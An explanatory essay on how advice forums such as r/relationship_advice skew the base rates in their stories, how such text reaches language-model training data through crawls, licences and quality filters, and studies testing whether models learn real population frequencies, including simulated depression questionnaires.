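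The rest of the gap probably comes from who tells the story. The psychologist Peter Ditto, whom VICE interviewed, points to the actor-observer asymmetry, in which people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. Someone who pushes past a stranger on the way to a train knows that they are late, but the stranger sees only rudeness. A post tells readers the writer's circumstances, so they tend to judge as the writer does. Many titles on the forum sound damning, such as one about spraying the neighbourhood children with a hose, but the writer then gives an excuse in the post.

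If storytelling explained the whole gap, readers would clear either party to a quarrel 82% of the time when that party posted it. In at least 64% of quarrels, they would then clear whichever party was writing and blame the other. The true figure is presumably lower, because some posters have the better case. Testing this would require both parties to describe the same event to separate groups of readers.

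### The rise of break-up advice

Reddit users have long joked that r/relationship_advice tells everyone to break up. George Shao, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo, tried to measure this. He told Pirate Wires (*Is Technology Destroying Marriage?*, 2025) that he took the forum's posts since 2010 and used AI to select the most upvoted comments and sort them by type of advice. Levkoff puts the total at 1.1 million comments in *Love, Unpacked with Logan*.

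About half of the comments now advise ending the relationship. Advice to set boundaries or go to therapy has also become more common, while advice to communicate, compromise or give each other space has declined. Samuel James, who discussed Shao's chart in the magazine Mere Orthodoxy, notes that break-up advice was already the most common kind in 2010. It was about 10% more common than advice to communicate then, and is about three times as common now. The increase was especially steep after 2020.

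According to Pirate Wires, Shao's "break-up advice" category covers telling people to walk away from or "cut contact" with someone, who could be a parent or friend rather than a partner. The figure is for popular comments, so the share of such advice among all comments could be lower because of the voting effects described above.

A simple explanation is that commenters have become harsher. The psychiatrist Boardman, in *The Relationship Advice Making us Lonelier*, argues that the data show a culture that has lost its tolerance for difficulty. She sees the same change among her patients, some of whom have cut off relatives over disagreements that an earlier generation might have worked through. This makes the explanation plausible, but her patients are a selected group too, and the chart alone can't show that commenters would judge the same story differently today. Levkoff mentions the more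 flattering possibility that commenters have become better at recognising unhealthy relationships, though she doubts it.

The situations could have become worse instead. Suppose, for illustration, that break-up advice wins in 80% of severe cases and 20% of ordinary ones. If severe cases rose from a sixth of posts to half, the overall share of break-up advice would rise from 30% to 50%, even though nobody had changed their mind. The same rise would occur if the mix of cases stayed fixed and commenters recommended leaving in 44% of ordinary cases instead of 20%. This is why the two explanations can't be distinguished from Shao's totals. To tell them apart, someone would have to rate the seriousness of the posts year by year, or show old posts to present-day commenters.

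Posters may also be closer to leaving than their stories suggest. One woman told Refinery29 (2021) that part of her wanted strangers to tell her to end the relationship so she would feel allowed to, though she was also willing to stay. Advice to communicate is not much use to someone who has already tried talking.

Some of the worst situations may never have happened. Users quoted by Pirate Wires complain about AI-written stories designed to attract attention, in which a supposedly wonderful fiancé turns out to be a violent criminal. According to the article, AI may also have written some of the popular replies, including one with 14,000 upvotes. Stories with an obvious villain would push up the share of break-up advice. But ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022, so AI-written posts can't explain why break-up advice was already the most common advice in 2010, or why its share grew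 before ChatGPT's release. People could always invent stories without AI, but how many did is unknown.

Errors in Shao's sorting are another possibility. If the AI caught every break-up comment but also put 10% of the others in that category, a true share of 44% would show up as about 50%. A constant error like this would distort the level much more than the trend. To create the trend, the error would have to grow over time, perhaps because the AI mistook newer phrases such as "red flag" for advice to break up. Pirate Wires gives no error rate, but people could check for these errors fairly cheaply by sorting a sample of comments from each year.

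The forum's growth may also have contributed. It started in 2009 and now has around 12 million members. As in the example with 11 and 101 voters, a larger crowd makes the most popular opinion win more reliably. Since break-up advice was already slightly ahead in 2010, its share of the top comments could have grown even if readers' opinions stayed the same. Growth can't be the only cause, though, because it should also have made advice about therapy and boundaries rarer, and that advice became more common.

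The top comments have probably changed, partly because commenters judge more harshly and partly because the stories are worse, but how much each contributes is unknown. If the stories have become worse, the replies may still suit them, and a language model that can distinguish severe cases from ordinary ones could learn to advise most couples to talk. If commenters have become harsher, the model would be trained on ordinary quarrels paired with advice to leave. From invented posts, it would learn how fiction writers and other chatbots portray bad relationships.

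## How advice text enters training data and how much it counts

A popular reply on an advice forum can enter a language model's training data through a web crawl, an archive of Reddit, a licence from Reddit or a copy on another site. Developers then filter the collected text and decide how often to use each part in training. A forum may therefore have much more or much less weight than its size on the web suggests.

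### Crawls, archives and copies

Most training text comes from web crawls, in which a program visits web pages and saves what it finds. The Common Crawl foundation publishes the best-known collection. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models rely overwhelmingly on crawled text, and that recent open datasets such as FineWeb and DCLM take all their text from Common Crawl. The advice in a crawl comes from newspaper columns, blogs, small forums and whatever Reddit threads the crawler can reach.

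Some developers add Reddit as a separate source. Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI built for its early OLMo models, includes 89 billion tokens from an archive of Reddit that ends in 2023. That is about 3% of the total, and it covers all subjects on the site. Dolma's developers stored each post and comment as a separate document because models trained that way did better on their tests. This separates each reply from the story that prompted it, so a model trained on this version has less chance to learn which stories call for advice to leave.

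Popular stories also spread to other sites. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors in July 2026 that podcasts in which people read Reddit posts aloud had become their own type of content. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can catch a word-for-word copy but will usually miss a retelling in new words. Presumably people retell the most dramatic stories, so those stories may appear several times in a training set that contains the average post once.

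### Licences and lawsuits

Reddit also sells access to its text. Fischer (2026) writes in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that the company expanded its partnership with Google in 2024, for a reported $60 million a year, and made a similar deal with OpenAI later that year.

It is unclear what will follow these agreements. Some analysts had expected a new agreement with Google by the end of July 2026. Reddit announced none, and its shares fell 21% the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). When an analyst asked whether Reddit might no longer be licensing data to Google and OpenAI in 2027, Huffman replied that "the range of outcomes is wide". In October the company said it would continue licensing its content. Its non-advertising revenue, which includes licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter, up 35% from a year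 earlier.

Reddit has sued Anthropic for allegedly taking its text without permission, and has sued the search company Perplexity AI and three others over alleged scraping, as Particle News' *Reddit tops Q3 forecasts, lifts outlook as AI ads power growth* mentions. Even if these allegations are true, they don't establish that the text was used for training. A search service could use a Reddit thread to answer a question without training a model on it.

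In October 2026 Reddit announced that people will have to log in to see much of the site, partly to stop scraping. It will test the change outside the United States first, and visitors who arrive through a search engine or a shared link will still see the linked thread. If the plan works, future public crawls will contain less recent Reddit text, and mainly developers with a licence will get the newest threads. The age of the threads could affect the advice a model learns. George Shao's analysis of r/relationship_advice suggests that the most popular comments have shifted towards recommending break-ups since 2010. If so, a model trained on an old archive would learn from replies that recommend breaking up less often than those in this year's threads.

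### From a share of the crawl to a share of training

Pretraining adds up the prediction error over every token. As a first approximation, then, a source's weight is the number of its tokens that the model sees, counting repeats:

share of source i = Nᵢ kᵢ rᵢ / Σⱼ Nⱼ kⱼ rⱼ

N is the number of tokens a source has in the crawl, k is the fraction left after filtering and deduplication, and r is the average number of times the model trains on each remaining token. The sum in the denominator runs over all sources.

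Suppose a crawl holds 1,000 billion tokens, of which 10 billion, or 1%, are personal advice. Cleaning and deduplication keep 20% of the advice but only 12% of everything else, perhaps because shops repeat the same text on thousands of web pages. That leaves 2 billion tokens of advice and about 119 billion of other text. A quality filter then keeps 30% of the advice and 15% of the rest, which leaves 0.6 billion and 17.8 billion tokens. Finally, the developer trains the model on the advice twice and on everything else once. Advice now accounts for 1.2 billion of the 19 billion training tokens, or a little over 6%.

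If the quality filter had instead kept advice at a quarter of the rate for other text, advice's final share would have been about 0.8%. The rates for advice are invented, but the overall reduction is realistic. Wettig and colleagues cleaned and deduplicated 1.64 trillion tokens down to 200 billion, about 12%, then selected about 30 billion of those to train each model.

OpenAI reweighted the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model. WebText2, a collection of web pages, supplied about 19 billion of the 499 billion tokens that OpenAI had prepared, or 4%. OpenAI sampled it so heavily that it made up 22% of the training text, while Common Crawl's share fell from 82% to 60%.

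### Filters that learn from upvotes

OpenAI gave WebText2 a high weight because it considered the text good, and it had judged quality by Reddit votes. To build the original WebText for GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. The collection therefore reflected what Reddit users thought was worth reading, but it contained few of their own conversations. For GPT-3, OpenAI also trained a filter to find Common Crawl text that resembled WebText and other trusted sources, so Reddit votes influenced the selection of pages that no Reddit user had voted on.

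A later filter was trained on forum answers themselves. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced the DCLM dataset, describes a small classifier trained on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web documents. The good examples included questions from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, each joined to its top-scoring answer, and 100,000 synthetic instructions and responses from OpenHermes 2.5. The classifier scored every document in the crawl by how closely its words and word pairs resembled those in the good examples, and the developers kept the top tenth.

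*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, rather than the encyclopaedia articles or books that developers conventionally use as a model of quality. The words that raise a document's score most, listed in *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), reflect this. They include "Why", "Question:", "Answer:", the forum's abbreviation "ELI5", and "Edit:", which Reddit users write before an addition to their post.

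Some good writing scores badly as a result. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined text that a classifier trained the same way had given zero probability of being high quality, and found that much of it was well written and informative. The classifier may have learned to treat news articles and other text not in question-and-answer form as low quality. Developers who reuse the classifier can inherit this bias. *GneissWeb* (2025), another open dataset, combines it with a second classifier that its developers trained.

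Questions on r/explainlikeimfive are mostly about how things work and rarely about personal matters such as marriage. So although the DCLM filter clearly favours text in the form of a forum answer, it may either keep or discard personal advice.

### How much social and forum text survives

Wettig and colleagues measured what is kept by DCLM's filter and by FineWeb-Edu, a filter that scores text for its educational value. They had a large language model label a sample of web pages by topic and format, then trained small classifiers to imitate its labels. They applied these classifiers to their 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text before and after filtering.

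| Kind of text | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social life (topic) | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums (format) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums (format) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal blogs (format) | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles (format) | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |

The social life category covers family, friends and relationships. Reddit threads count as comment sections, and Quora and Stack Exchange count as question-and-answer forums. The DCLM filter more than triples the share of question-and-answer forums and raises the share of comment sections by half, but it slightly reduces the share of text about social life. FineWeb-Edu removes most text about social life, presumably because it has little educational value.

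Topic and format were nearly independent overall, so multiplying their shares gives a rough estimate of how much text is both about social life and from a forum. In the cleaned crawl, the estimate is 4.8% of 9.1%, or about 0.4%. It rises to about 0.7% after the DCLM filter but falls to 0.07% after FineWeb-Edu, a ninefold difference between the two filters. The true figures are probably higher, because people discuss relationships on forums more than they discuss most other topics.

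Even 0.4% of a pretraining run as large as Olmo 3's would be about 26 billion tokens. For a question about a forgotten anniversary, though, forums' share of text about relationships matters more than their share of all text, because text on unrelated topics is of little use. If topic and format are independent, forums supply about 9% of the social-life text in the cleaned crawl, 15% after the DCLM filter and 6% after FineWeb-Edu. Personal blogs supply more than forums in all three cases. Blogs are also a selected sample, but people write them for different reasons, and many entries describe days when nothing went wrong.

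The DCLM filter keeps the share of social-life text nearly constant but may change which documents make up that share. Wettig and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen text with the same mix of topics and formats as each filter's output. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM's, so much of the DCLM filter's effect seems to come from which documents it keeps within each category. The remaining social-life text could contain more threads about problems and fewer family newsletters, but it is unknown whether the problems are also more serious.

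The predicted best mix of topics also depends on the benchmark. The researchers used hundreds of very small models to predict which mix would score highest on each of two tests. The mix for MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, contained only 0.1% social life text, compared with 6.1% for HellaSwag, which tests predictions of how everyday scenes continue. The method is sensitive to noise, but a developer who selected text purely for exam results might remove nearly everything about relationships without considering personal advice.

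### Votes as training data after pretraining

Researchers have also used advice text after pretraining. *TuringAdvice* collected 616,000 pieces of advice on 188,000 situations from ten forums, including r/relationships, r/marriage and r/legaladvice, and fine-tuned models to write a reply to each situation.

Votes also make it possible to train models on comparisons between comments. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments on the same post and treats the higher-scoring comment as the better one. Because early comments have more time to collect votes, the dataset includes only pairs in which the higher-scoring comment was posted later. It draws on 18 forums, including r/legaladvice, r/askhr and r/explainlikeimfive, but none is devoted to relationships.

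Anthropic's researchers had used votes in a similar way in 2021 to train preference models, another name for reward models. The models first learned from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and from edits to Wikipedia, then from a smaller number of comparisons made specifically to train them. The first step reduced how many of these comparisons the models needed.

Vote-based comparisons can exaggerate a crowd's preference. A preference model usually gives each answer a score s, and treats the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as:

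P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

In the earlier example of a divided readership, 60% prefer "leave him" to "talk to him". If the model learned from individual readers' choices, the best-fitting difference in scores would be ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. But with 101 voters per thread, "leave him" wins about 98% of the time, so a model that learned only from which reply won would learn a difference of ln(0.98 / 0.02), or about 3.9. A developer who used the second model's scores to train an assistant would push it towards break-up advice much harder than the readers' opinions justify.

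Votes are also a noisy measure of how helpful a reply is. *TuringAdvice* compared the top-scoring reply with the runner-up for 200 popular posts. Paid raters preferred the runner-up 41% of the time, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The raters agreed with the voters more often than chance, but a dataset that labels the top reply as better would still often contradict the raters.

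### Scruples and Social Chemistry 101

Scruples, a 2020 dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, turns advice text into explicit examples of moral judgment. It contains about 32,000 stories from r/AmITheAsshole and 625,000 judgments that commenters made about them. Because it records how many commenters gave each verdict, a model can learn that a case divided readers, which the forum's single label doesn't show. In a separate part of the dataset, paid workers compared pairs of actions and chose the less ethical one.

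Social Chemistry 101 takes only the situations from its sources. Paid workers read short descriptions of them and wrote rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lists the four sources: r/AmITheAsshole, r/confessions, the newspaper advice column Dear Abby, and ROCStories, a collection of short stories about everyday life. People who wrote to the first three had a reason to confess, ask for advice or defend themselves. ROCStories adds more ordinary events.

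The workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule, choosing from five options from under 1% to over 90%. These answers are guesses about public opinion and can't replace a survey. All the workers lived in the United States, and the developers collected the data between November 2019 and May 2020. Most of the 292,000 rules have a label from only one worker, so a user of the dataset can't tell a widely shared norm from one person's opinion. The developers collected answers from 50 workers for each of 400 rules, 100 from each source.

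Both datasets contain mainly injunctive norms (judgments about what people should do) and don't record how often people do the things being judged. A model trained on them could still learn a mistaken descriptive norm (a belief about what people usually do) if it treated situations that are common in the data as common in life.

### What is known about current models

The most direct account of how developers of commercial models use Reddit's text comes from Reddit, which sells it. Reddit (2026) told investors in July that developers use the text for training, for post-training "to teach models how to talk", as a search index and for grounding, in which a chatbot bases an answer on text it has looked up. Reddit has an interest in making its data sound indispensable, but the list is plausible, and Google and OpenAI are unlikely to pay for text they don't use.

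The licences are public knowledge, but Google and OpenAI don't publish which forums they include in training, how many times they repeat each thread, or whether they train on the votes. Either company could have excluded r/relationship_advice or given it extra weight. Anyone can download Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and the Stanford comparisons, but it is not known whether the leading commercial models were trained on them.

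Developers that release their models' weights may also say little about the training text. Wettig and colleagues note that Meta's report on Llama 3 briefly mentions using classifiers to reduce the share of over-represented kinds of web text. If personal stories were among those kinds, they made up a smaller share of Llama 3's training data than of the web. Outsiders can sometimes estimate part of an undisclosed data mix. A 2024 study did so for several models by examining their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The way a tokenizer divides words depends on the text used to build it. Such estimates work for broad categories such as languages and computer code, but relationship advice is probably too small a category to detect.

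## Which base rates models learn

Knowing exactly how much forum text a model was trained on would not be enough to tell which base rates it learned. Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in its text, but that text includes surveys and statistics as well as stories, and the model may learn to distinguish between them.

### What next-token prediction rewards

In the invented example of the forgotten anniversaries, 5% of cases in real life came with serious trouble, compared with half of those on the forum. Suppose a model has read the opening of such a post and assigns a probability q to the relationship being in serious trouble. If the rest of the post shows that it is, the model's loss (the error that training reduces) is −log q. Otherwise the loss is −log(1 − q). When a share p of the posts describe serious trouble, the average loss is:

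−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest when q, the model's prediction, equals p, the frequency in the training text. On the forum p is 0.5, so a model that predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. A model that predicts 5%, which is correct for couples in general, has an average loss of 1.52. Training on these posts would move the second model's prediction towards 50%, which is correct for the posts but not for couples in general. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that next-token prediction treats all training text equally and optimises for likelihood, not truth.

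How often things appear in text differs from how often they occur in the world, partly because of who writes and partly because of reporting bias, the tendency of text to overrepresent unusual things and underrepresent ordinary ones. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) trace this bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people give only as much information as the listener needs. Writers seldom need to mention that a banana is yellow, for example. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana", although most people agree that bananas are typically yellow.

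Reporting bias would affect a forum even if its posters were a random sample of people in relationships. Someone whose partner forgot this year's anniversary may not mention the previous five, which the partner remembered, because they seem irrelevant to the complaint. The post would then include only the forgotten anniversary, although the partner remembered five out of six.

### Why skewed text need not produce skewed beliefs

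A model doesn't learn a single probability for serious trouble. The text before each prediction usually reveals what kind of document the model is reading. A title that gives two people's ages and genders suggests a relationship forum, while a heading such as "Percentage of respondents, by marital status" suggests a survey report. A model that can tell them apart will have a lower loss if it predicts differently in each. Its prediction is then a weighted average over the possible sources:

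p(outcome | context) = Σ p(source | context) × p(outcome | source, context)

Suppose the rate of serious trouble is 50% in forum posts and 5% in survey reports. If the context implies a 90% chance that the text is a forum post and a 10% chance that it is a survey report, the model predicts a rate of 45.5%. If those chances are reversed, it predicts 9.5%. So a model trained on a million unhappy stories and a single good survey could still give the survey's figure when someone asks for a statistic.

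But this argument holds only if someone has published the relevant figure and the model uses it when needed. Nobody seems to have surveyed how often a forgotten anniversary comes with serious trouble. A person who tells a chatbot about a forgotten anniversary also writes much like a forum poster, so the model might rely on the forum's frequencies even if it could recite a survey figure.

### Early tests with colours and events

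In 2020, Shwartz and Choi found that language models overestimate rare events and actions. Paik and colleagues based their own test on colour, because the colours of objects are easy to check. They asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. In Google's book collection, a colour word came directly before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as cars. Reporting bias would produce this difference, since people rarely mention the usual colour of a carrot.

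The researchers then tested 14 text-only models, all small by present standards. Their colour predictions correlated more strongly with the colours mentioned in text than with people's judgements. One model, RoBERTa, ranked "green" first when asked for the colour of most bananas.

Much larger models did better. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the same objects. Choosing the colour that most often precedes an object's name in books gave the right answer for 36.3% of objects, and the best small models did about as well. The largest model, a version of Google's PaLM, was right for 64.9%. For objects with one typical colour, it was right for 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for the book counts.

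As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with human judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the book counts fell slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may learn what words like "most" imply. A writer who mentions a green banana rarely claims that most bananas are green, so a model that uses the word "most" as evidence can ignore many misleading examples. This fits the argument that models can separate different kinds of evidence. However, the book collection is only a stand-in for the text the models trained on.

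PaLM's 64.9% also depended on the five solved examples in the researchers' prompt. Without them, the same model got only 42.6%. It presumably had the knowledge both times, but the examples helped it use that knowledge. People who ask a chatbot for advice don't provide solved examples of base rates.

Events resemble personal problems more than colours do. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested which sentence in a pair five models assigned a higher probability to. Some pairs contrasted a possible event with an impossible one, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. The models favoured the possible event in 93% to 98% of these pairs. Other pairs contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. The models favoured the likely event in 74% to 84% of these pairs,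 while people's ratings favoured it in 95%.

Almost everything described on an advice forum is possible, so a model that gives advice has to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Larger models did this more accurately, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did worse than people. Today's models are far more capable, and many would probably get nearly all of these pairs right. But a model can rank a nanny tutoring a boy as more likely than a boy tutoring a nanny without having a number for either event's base rate.

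### Testing models against ten national datasets

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models know the numbers. They took ten large datasets about the US population:

- **Income and work:** the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the Survey of Consumer Finances and labour statistics on occupations
- **Health:** two health surveys from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a survey of medical spending and a survey of drug use and mental health
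- **Society:** the General Social Survey, statistics on college degrees and FBI arrest records

They built 169 tasks from these. In 75, the model has to give the distribution of one variable by one characteristic, such as marijuana use by age. The other 94 cover yes-or-no outcomes broken down by two to five characteristics, such as diabetes by age, sex and income.

The researchers asked the model about each group in two ways. In the first, they asked about one person, such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, with "A. yes" and "B. no" as the options. They read off the probabilities that the model assigned to A and B as its next token, and rescaled them to add up to 1. If A had a probability of 0.01 and B had 0.03, the model's estimate was 25%. They averaged over different orders of the options to cancel out any preference for a particular letter. In the second, they asked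 directly for the probability that a 16-year-old had used marijuana. The model chose from 0%, 100% and twenty ranges of five percentage points, and the researchers used the midpoint of the range it chose.

To score a task, they measured the distance D between the model's distribution and the true one. This is the sum of the absolute differences for every answer, averaged over the groups according to their size. The score then compares the model's distance with that of two strategies that need hardly any knowledge:

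score = 100 × max(1 − D(model) / min(D(uniform), D(0/1)), 0)

The uniform strategy gives every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, the 0/1 strategy always predicts whichever answer is more common overall. A model scores 0 if it does no better than the more accurate of these two strategies, and 100 if its error is within the sampling noise, since the true figures come from samples.

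To simplify the marijuana task, suppose there are only two age groups of equal size, and that 20% of the 16-year-olds and 40% of the 70-year-olds have used marijuana (both figures are invented). A model that estimates 25% and 60% is off by 5 and 20 percentage points, or 12.5 on average. For a yes-or-no question, D is twice this average, but the factor of two cancels in the formula. Answering 50% for everyone is off by 30 and 10 points, or 20 on average. Answering "no" for everyone is off by 20 and 40 points, or 30 on average. The score compares the model with the better of these two simple strategies, so it is 100 × (1 − 12.5/20) = 37.5.

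Suppose someone knows only that 30% of the whole population have used marijuana, and gives that figure for both groups. They miss by 10 points each time and score 50. The model ranked the two groups correctly but did worse than this person, who treated them as identical.

The models' results were similar to this example. When Plečko and colleagues used the letter probabilities, the best models averaged 22 out of 100 on the tasks with one characteristic and 17 on those with several. When they asked the models for probabilities directly, the best averages were 41 and 33. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, beat the open-weight models (those anyone can download) on 63 of the tasks with several characteristics, but always answering with the population mean would score 46 on the same tasks. According to the researchers, if that baseline were counted as zero, every model would score close to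 zero.

The scores of 22 and 17 probably understate how well the models have learned base rates. If 20% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana, the best single answer about an unknown 16-year-old is "no". A model that has learned the exact figure, and has also learned to give the best answer, might put nearly all its probability on "no" and be scored as if it had not learned the figure. The scores for direct questions avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about base rates.

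Even those scores can be harsh when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 92% of a group has health insurance, answering "yes" for everyone misses by only 8 points, so a model that estimates 80% misses by 12 and scores 0. The comparison with the population mean is also strict, because it assumes knowledge of the correct mean. But it is reasonable, because a user who asks for advice needs the chatbot to know at least that much.

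### What did not raise the scores

Post-training made little difference. Plečko and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models on the 94 tasks that involved several characteristics. On average, the tuned versions did as well as the base models or somewhat better. Tuning raised scores from zero on a number of tasks and lowered them on a few others, but all the models still did poorly, and their weaknesses mostly dated from pretraining.

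The researchers also tried to teach two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the correct frequencies through stories. They drew 2,500 people from the drug survey and had another model write a short story about each one, then did the same with one of the health surveys. One story described Ethan, a 22-year-old bookshop worker who had never tried marijuana, cocaine or heroin. Each habit or illness appeared in the stories about as often as in the surveys. The stories had no reporting bias because the instructions required them to include every fact, even the dull ones.

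After training on the drug stories, Llama 3 improved on 6 of the 10 tasks with one characteristic when the researchers asked for probabilities directly, and Mistral improved on 3. Neither model improved on any of the 33 tasks with several characteristics. After training on the health stories, some scores rose and others fell. Reading the letter probabilities showed no consistent gains either, although that method should have suited this kind of training better.

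This result complicates the idea that models absorb base rates by counting stories. If thousands of stories with the right frequencies barely change a model's estimates, a similar number with the wrong frequencies might not change them much either. But the experiment was tiny compared with pretraining, and when its 2,500 people are split by age, sex, race and education, many groups have only a few stories. By contrast, a forum can contain hundreds of thousands of stories about the same few situations.

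Web search didn't help in the one test of it. GPT-4.1 had scored zero on 11 tasks, eight of them about marijuana use, and it still scored zero on all 11 when it could search the web for each question. The researchers had expected an improvement. They tested search only on the model's worst tasks, so it may be more useful on others.

A search can also return accurate information about the wrong population. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Facts*, gave GPT-5.1 and other models 50 YouTube comments about a new film or song and asked, for example, what share were positive. The models did much better than chance. A chatbot that looks up threads about forgotten anniversaries might likewise summarise the replies well, but it would be reporting the forum's frequencies rather than those of the general population.

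The models did best on arrest records, the census, college degrees and occupations. Government websites publish detailed tables for three of these four datasets, so the models may have trained on the figures. This would support the view that models can learn frequencies from statistics. The researchers checked two of the models for signs that they had memorised the questions and found none, but a model could learn a published table without seeing the question. Most of the problems that people bring to an advice forum have no similar official tables.

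### Newer models

The models that Plečko and colleagues tested are now old, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models on the same tasks. Two related tests from 2026 had mixed results.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, compared models with an international survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided the respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, age, sex, education and other characteristics, and asked the models to answer as a member of each group. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemma 4, along with versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on survey answers. In 157 of 164 runs, giving the survey average for every group was at least as accurate as the model.

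The models' answers were usually fairly close to that average, with a median error of about 17% of the answer scale, or roughly half a step on a four-point scale. But they were very poor at reproducing which groups resemble each other, with a median score of 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the models were open-weight with 31 billion parameters or fewer, and only four runs used Terra, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

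The strongest models look better in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026). Imam gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how a particular group had answered. On 2,145 sets of recent group answers, assuming that every group matched the national result put about 5.1% of the answers in the wrong category. The Claude models put between 3.7% and 3.9% in the wrong category. Imam's company sells a rival model, which did worse on this test, so he had no commercial reason to favour Claude.

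Current models can therefore adjust an average sensibly for a particular group, at least on familiar topics. About 85% of these answers were to questions that pollsters had asked in earlier years, and the models may have trained on the earlier results. More importantly, Imam supplied the national figure to the models. A person asking for advice gives details about their own case but almost never the base rate, which the model must already have learned.

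### Simulated patients with too many symptoms

A model that overestimates how serious typical situations are should also overestimate how many people are unwell. Keough (2026) tested this for depression in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* by having four inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) fill in mental-health questionnaires as people from 120 demographic groups. Half the prompts described the person as a clinician would, and half were in the first person, as a user might introduce themselves to a chatbot. Keough instructed the models to answer according to how likely the symptoms were in each group. Running each prompt 30 times per model produced 28,800 responses.

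One of the questionnaires was the PHQ-8, which asks about eight symptoms of depression and gives a total from 0 to 24. Keough compared the models' totals with those of US adults in a national health survey from 2005 to 2018. The models' totals were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high for every group with a usable national figure. The average adult in the survey scored about 3. Among the simulated people, 18.2% scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for considering treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

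Some of the gap comes from the choice of comparison. The largest error, 5.5 points, was for people on low incomes, but the prompts also said they were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for this group. Real adults who match both descriptions have higher scores, and comparing the models with them reduces this error to 4.2 points, so the overall range becomes 2.8 to 4.2. Using survey data from 2021 to 2023 reduces the gaps by a further 0.9 to 1.3 points, but that survey also switched from interviews to self-completed questionnaires, which may have made people more willing to admit symptoms. The models' answers also resemble self-completed questionnaires, so part of the original gap may come from comparing them with interviews.

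The prompts also suggested a screening for mental illness, and people being screened have more symptoms than the general public. When Keough compared the models with ordinary primary care patients, about half of the average gap remained. A model whose answers described patients instead of all adults would have been partly right, but about a different population. A chatbot could make the same substitution when a user mentions feeling low.

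The models gave too many people mild depression and too few people either good health or severe illness. About 77% of real adults score 4 or less, but 55% of the simulated ones scored between 5 and 9, the range for mild symptoms. About one real adult in 170 scores 20 or more, but none of the 14,400 simulated people in the comparison did, even though a dramatic forum might lead one to expect severe cases. (Keough left transgender people out of these comparisons because no suitable national figures exist for them.)

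Models that tend to avoid the ends of a scale could produce the same pattern. Real adults chose the lowest option for 75% of the PHQ-8's questions, while the models chose it for 34%. If the models answered one step too high in the 41% of answers that make up this difference, the average total would rise by 0.41 × 8, or about 3.3 points. The models also avoided the highest option, both on this questionnaire and on ones about anxiety and alcohol. We can't tell from Keough's data whether the models overestimated how common symptoms are or just preferred the middle options. If they just preferred the middle options, the scores are weaker evidence of what a chatbot would assume when it gives advice in ordinary prose.

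Nearly every simulated patient looked believable individually. Of those who scored 10 or more, 97.3% met a basic diagnostic rule requiring either low mood or loss of interest among the main symptoms. The error appeared only when Keough looked at the patients as a group. A mistaken base rate in personal advice would be equally hard to notice, since a reader who sees a single answer about an anniversary can't tell that the chatbot gives the same warning to nearly everyone.

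### Whether advice forums are the cause

Neither Plečko and colleagues nor Keough shows that advice forums caused the errors they found. They compared models' answers with surveys but didn't examine or change the training text. Medical textbooks, case reports and charity leaflets also describe more people with depression than without it, and could have had the same effect. To separate these causes, someone would have to retrain the same model on different amounts of forum text.

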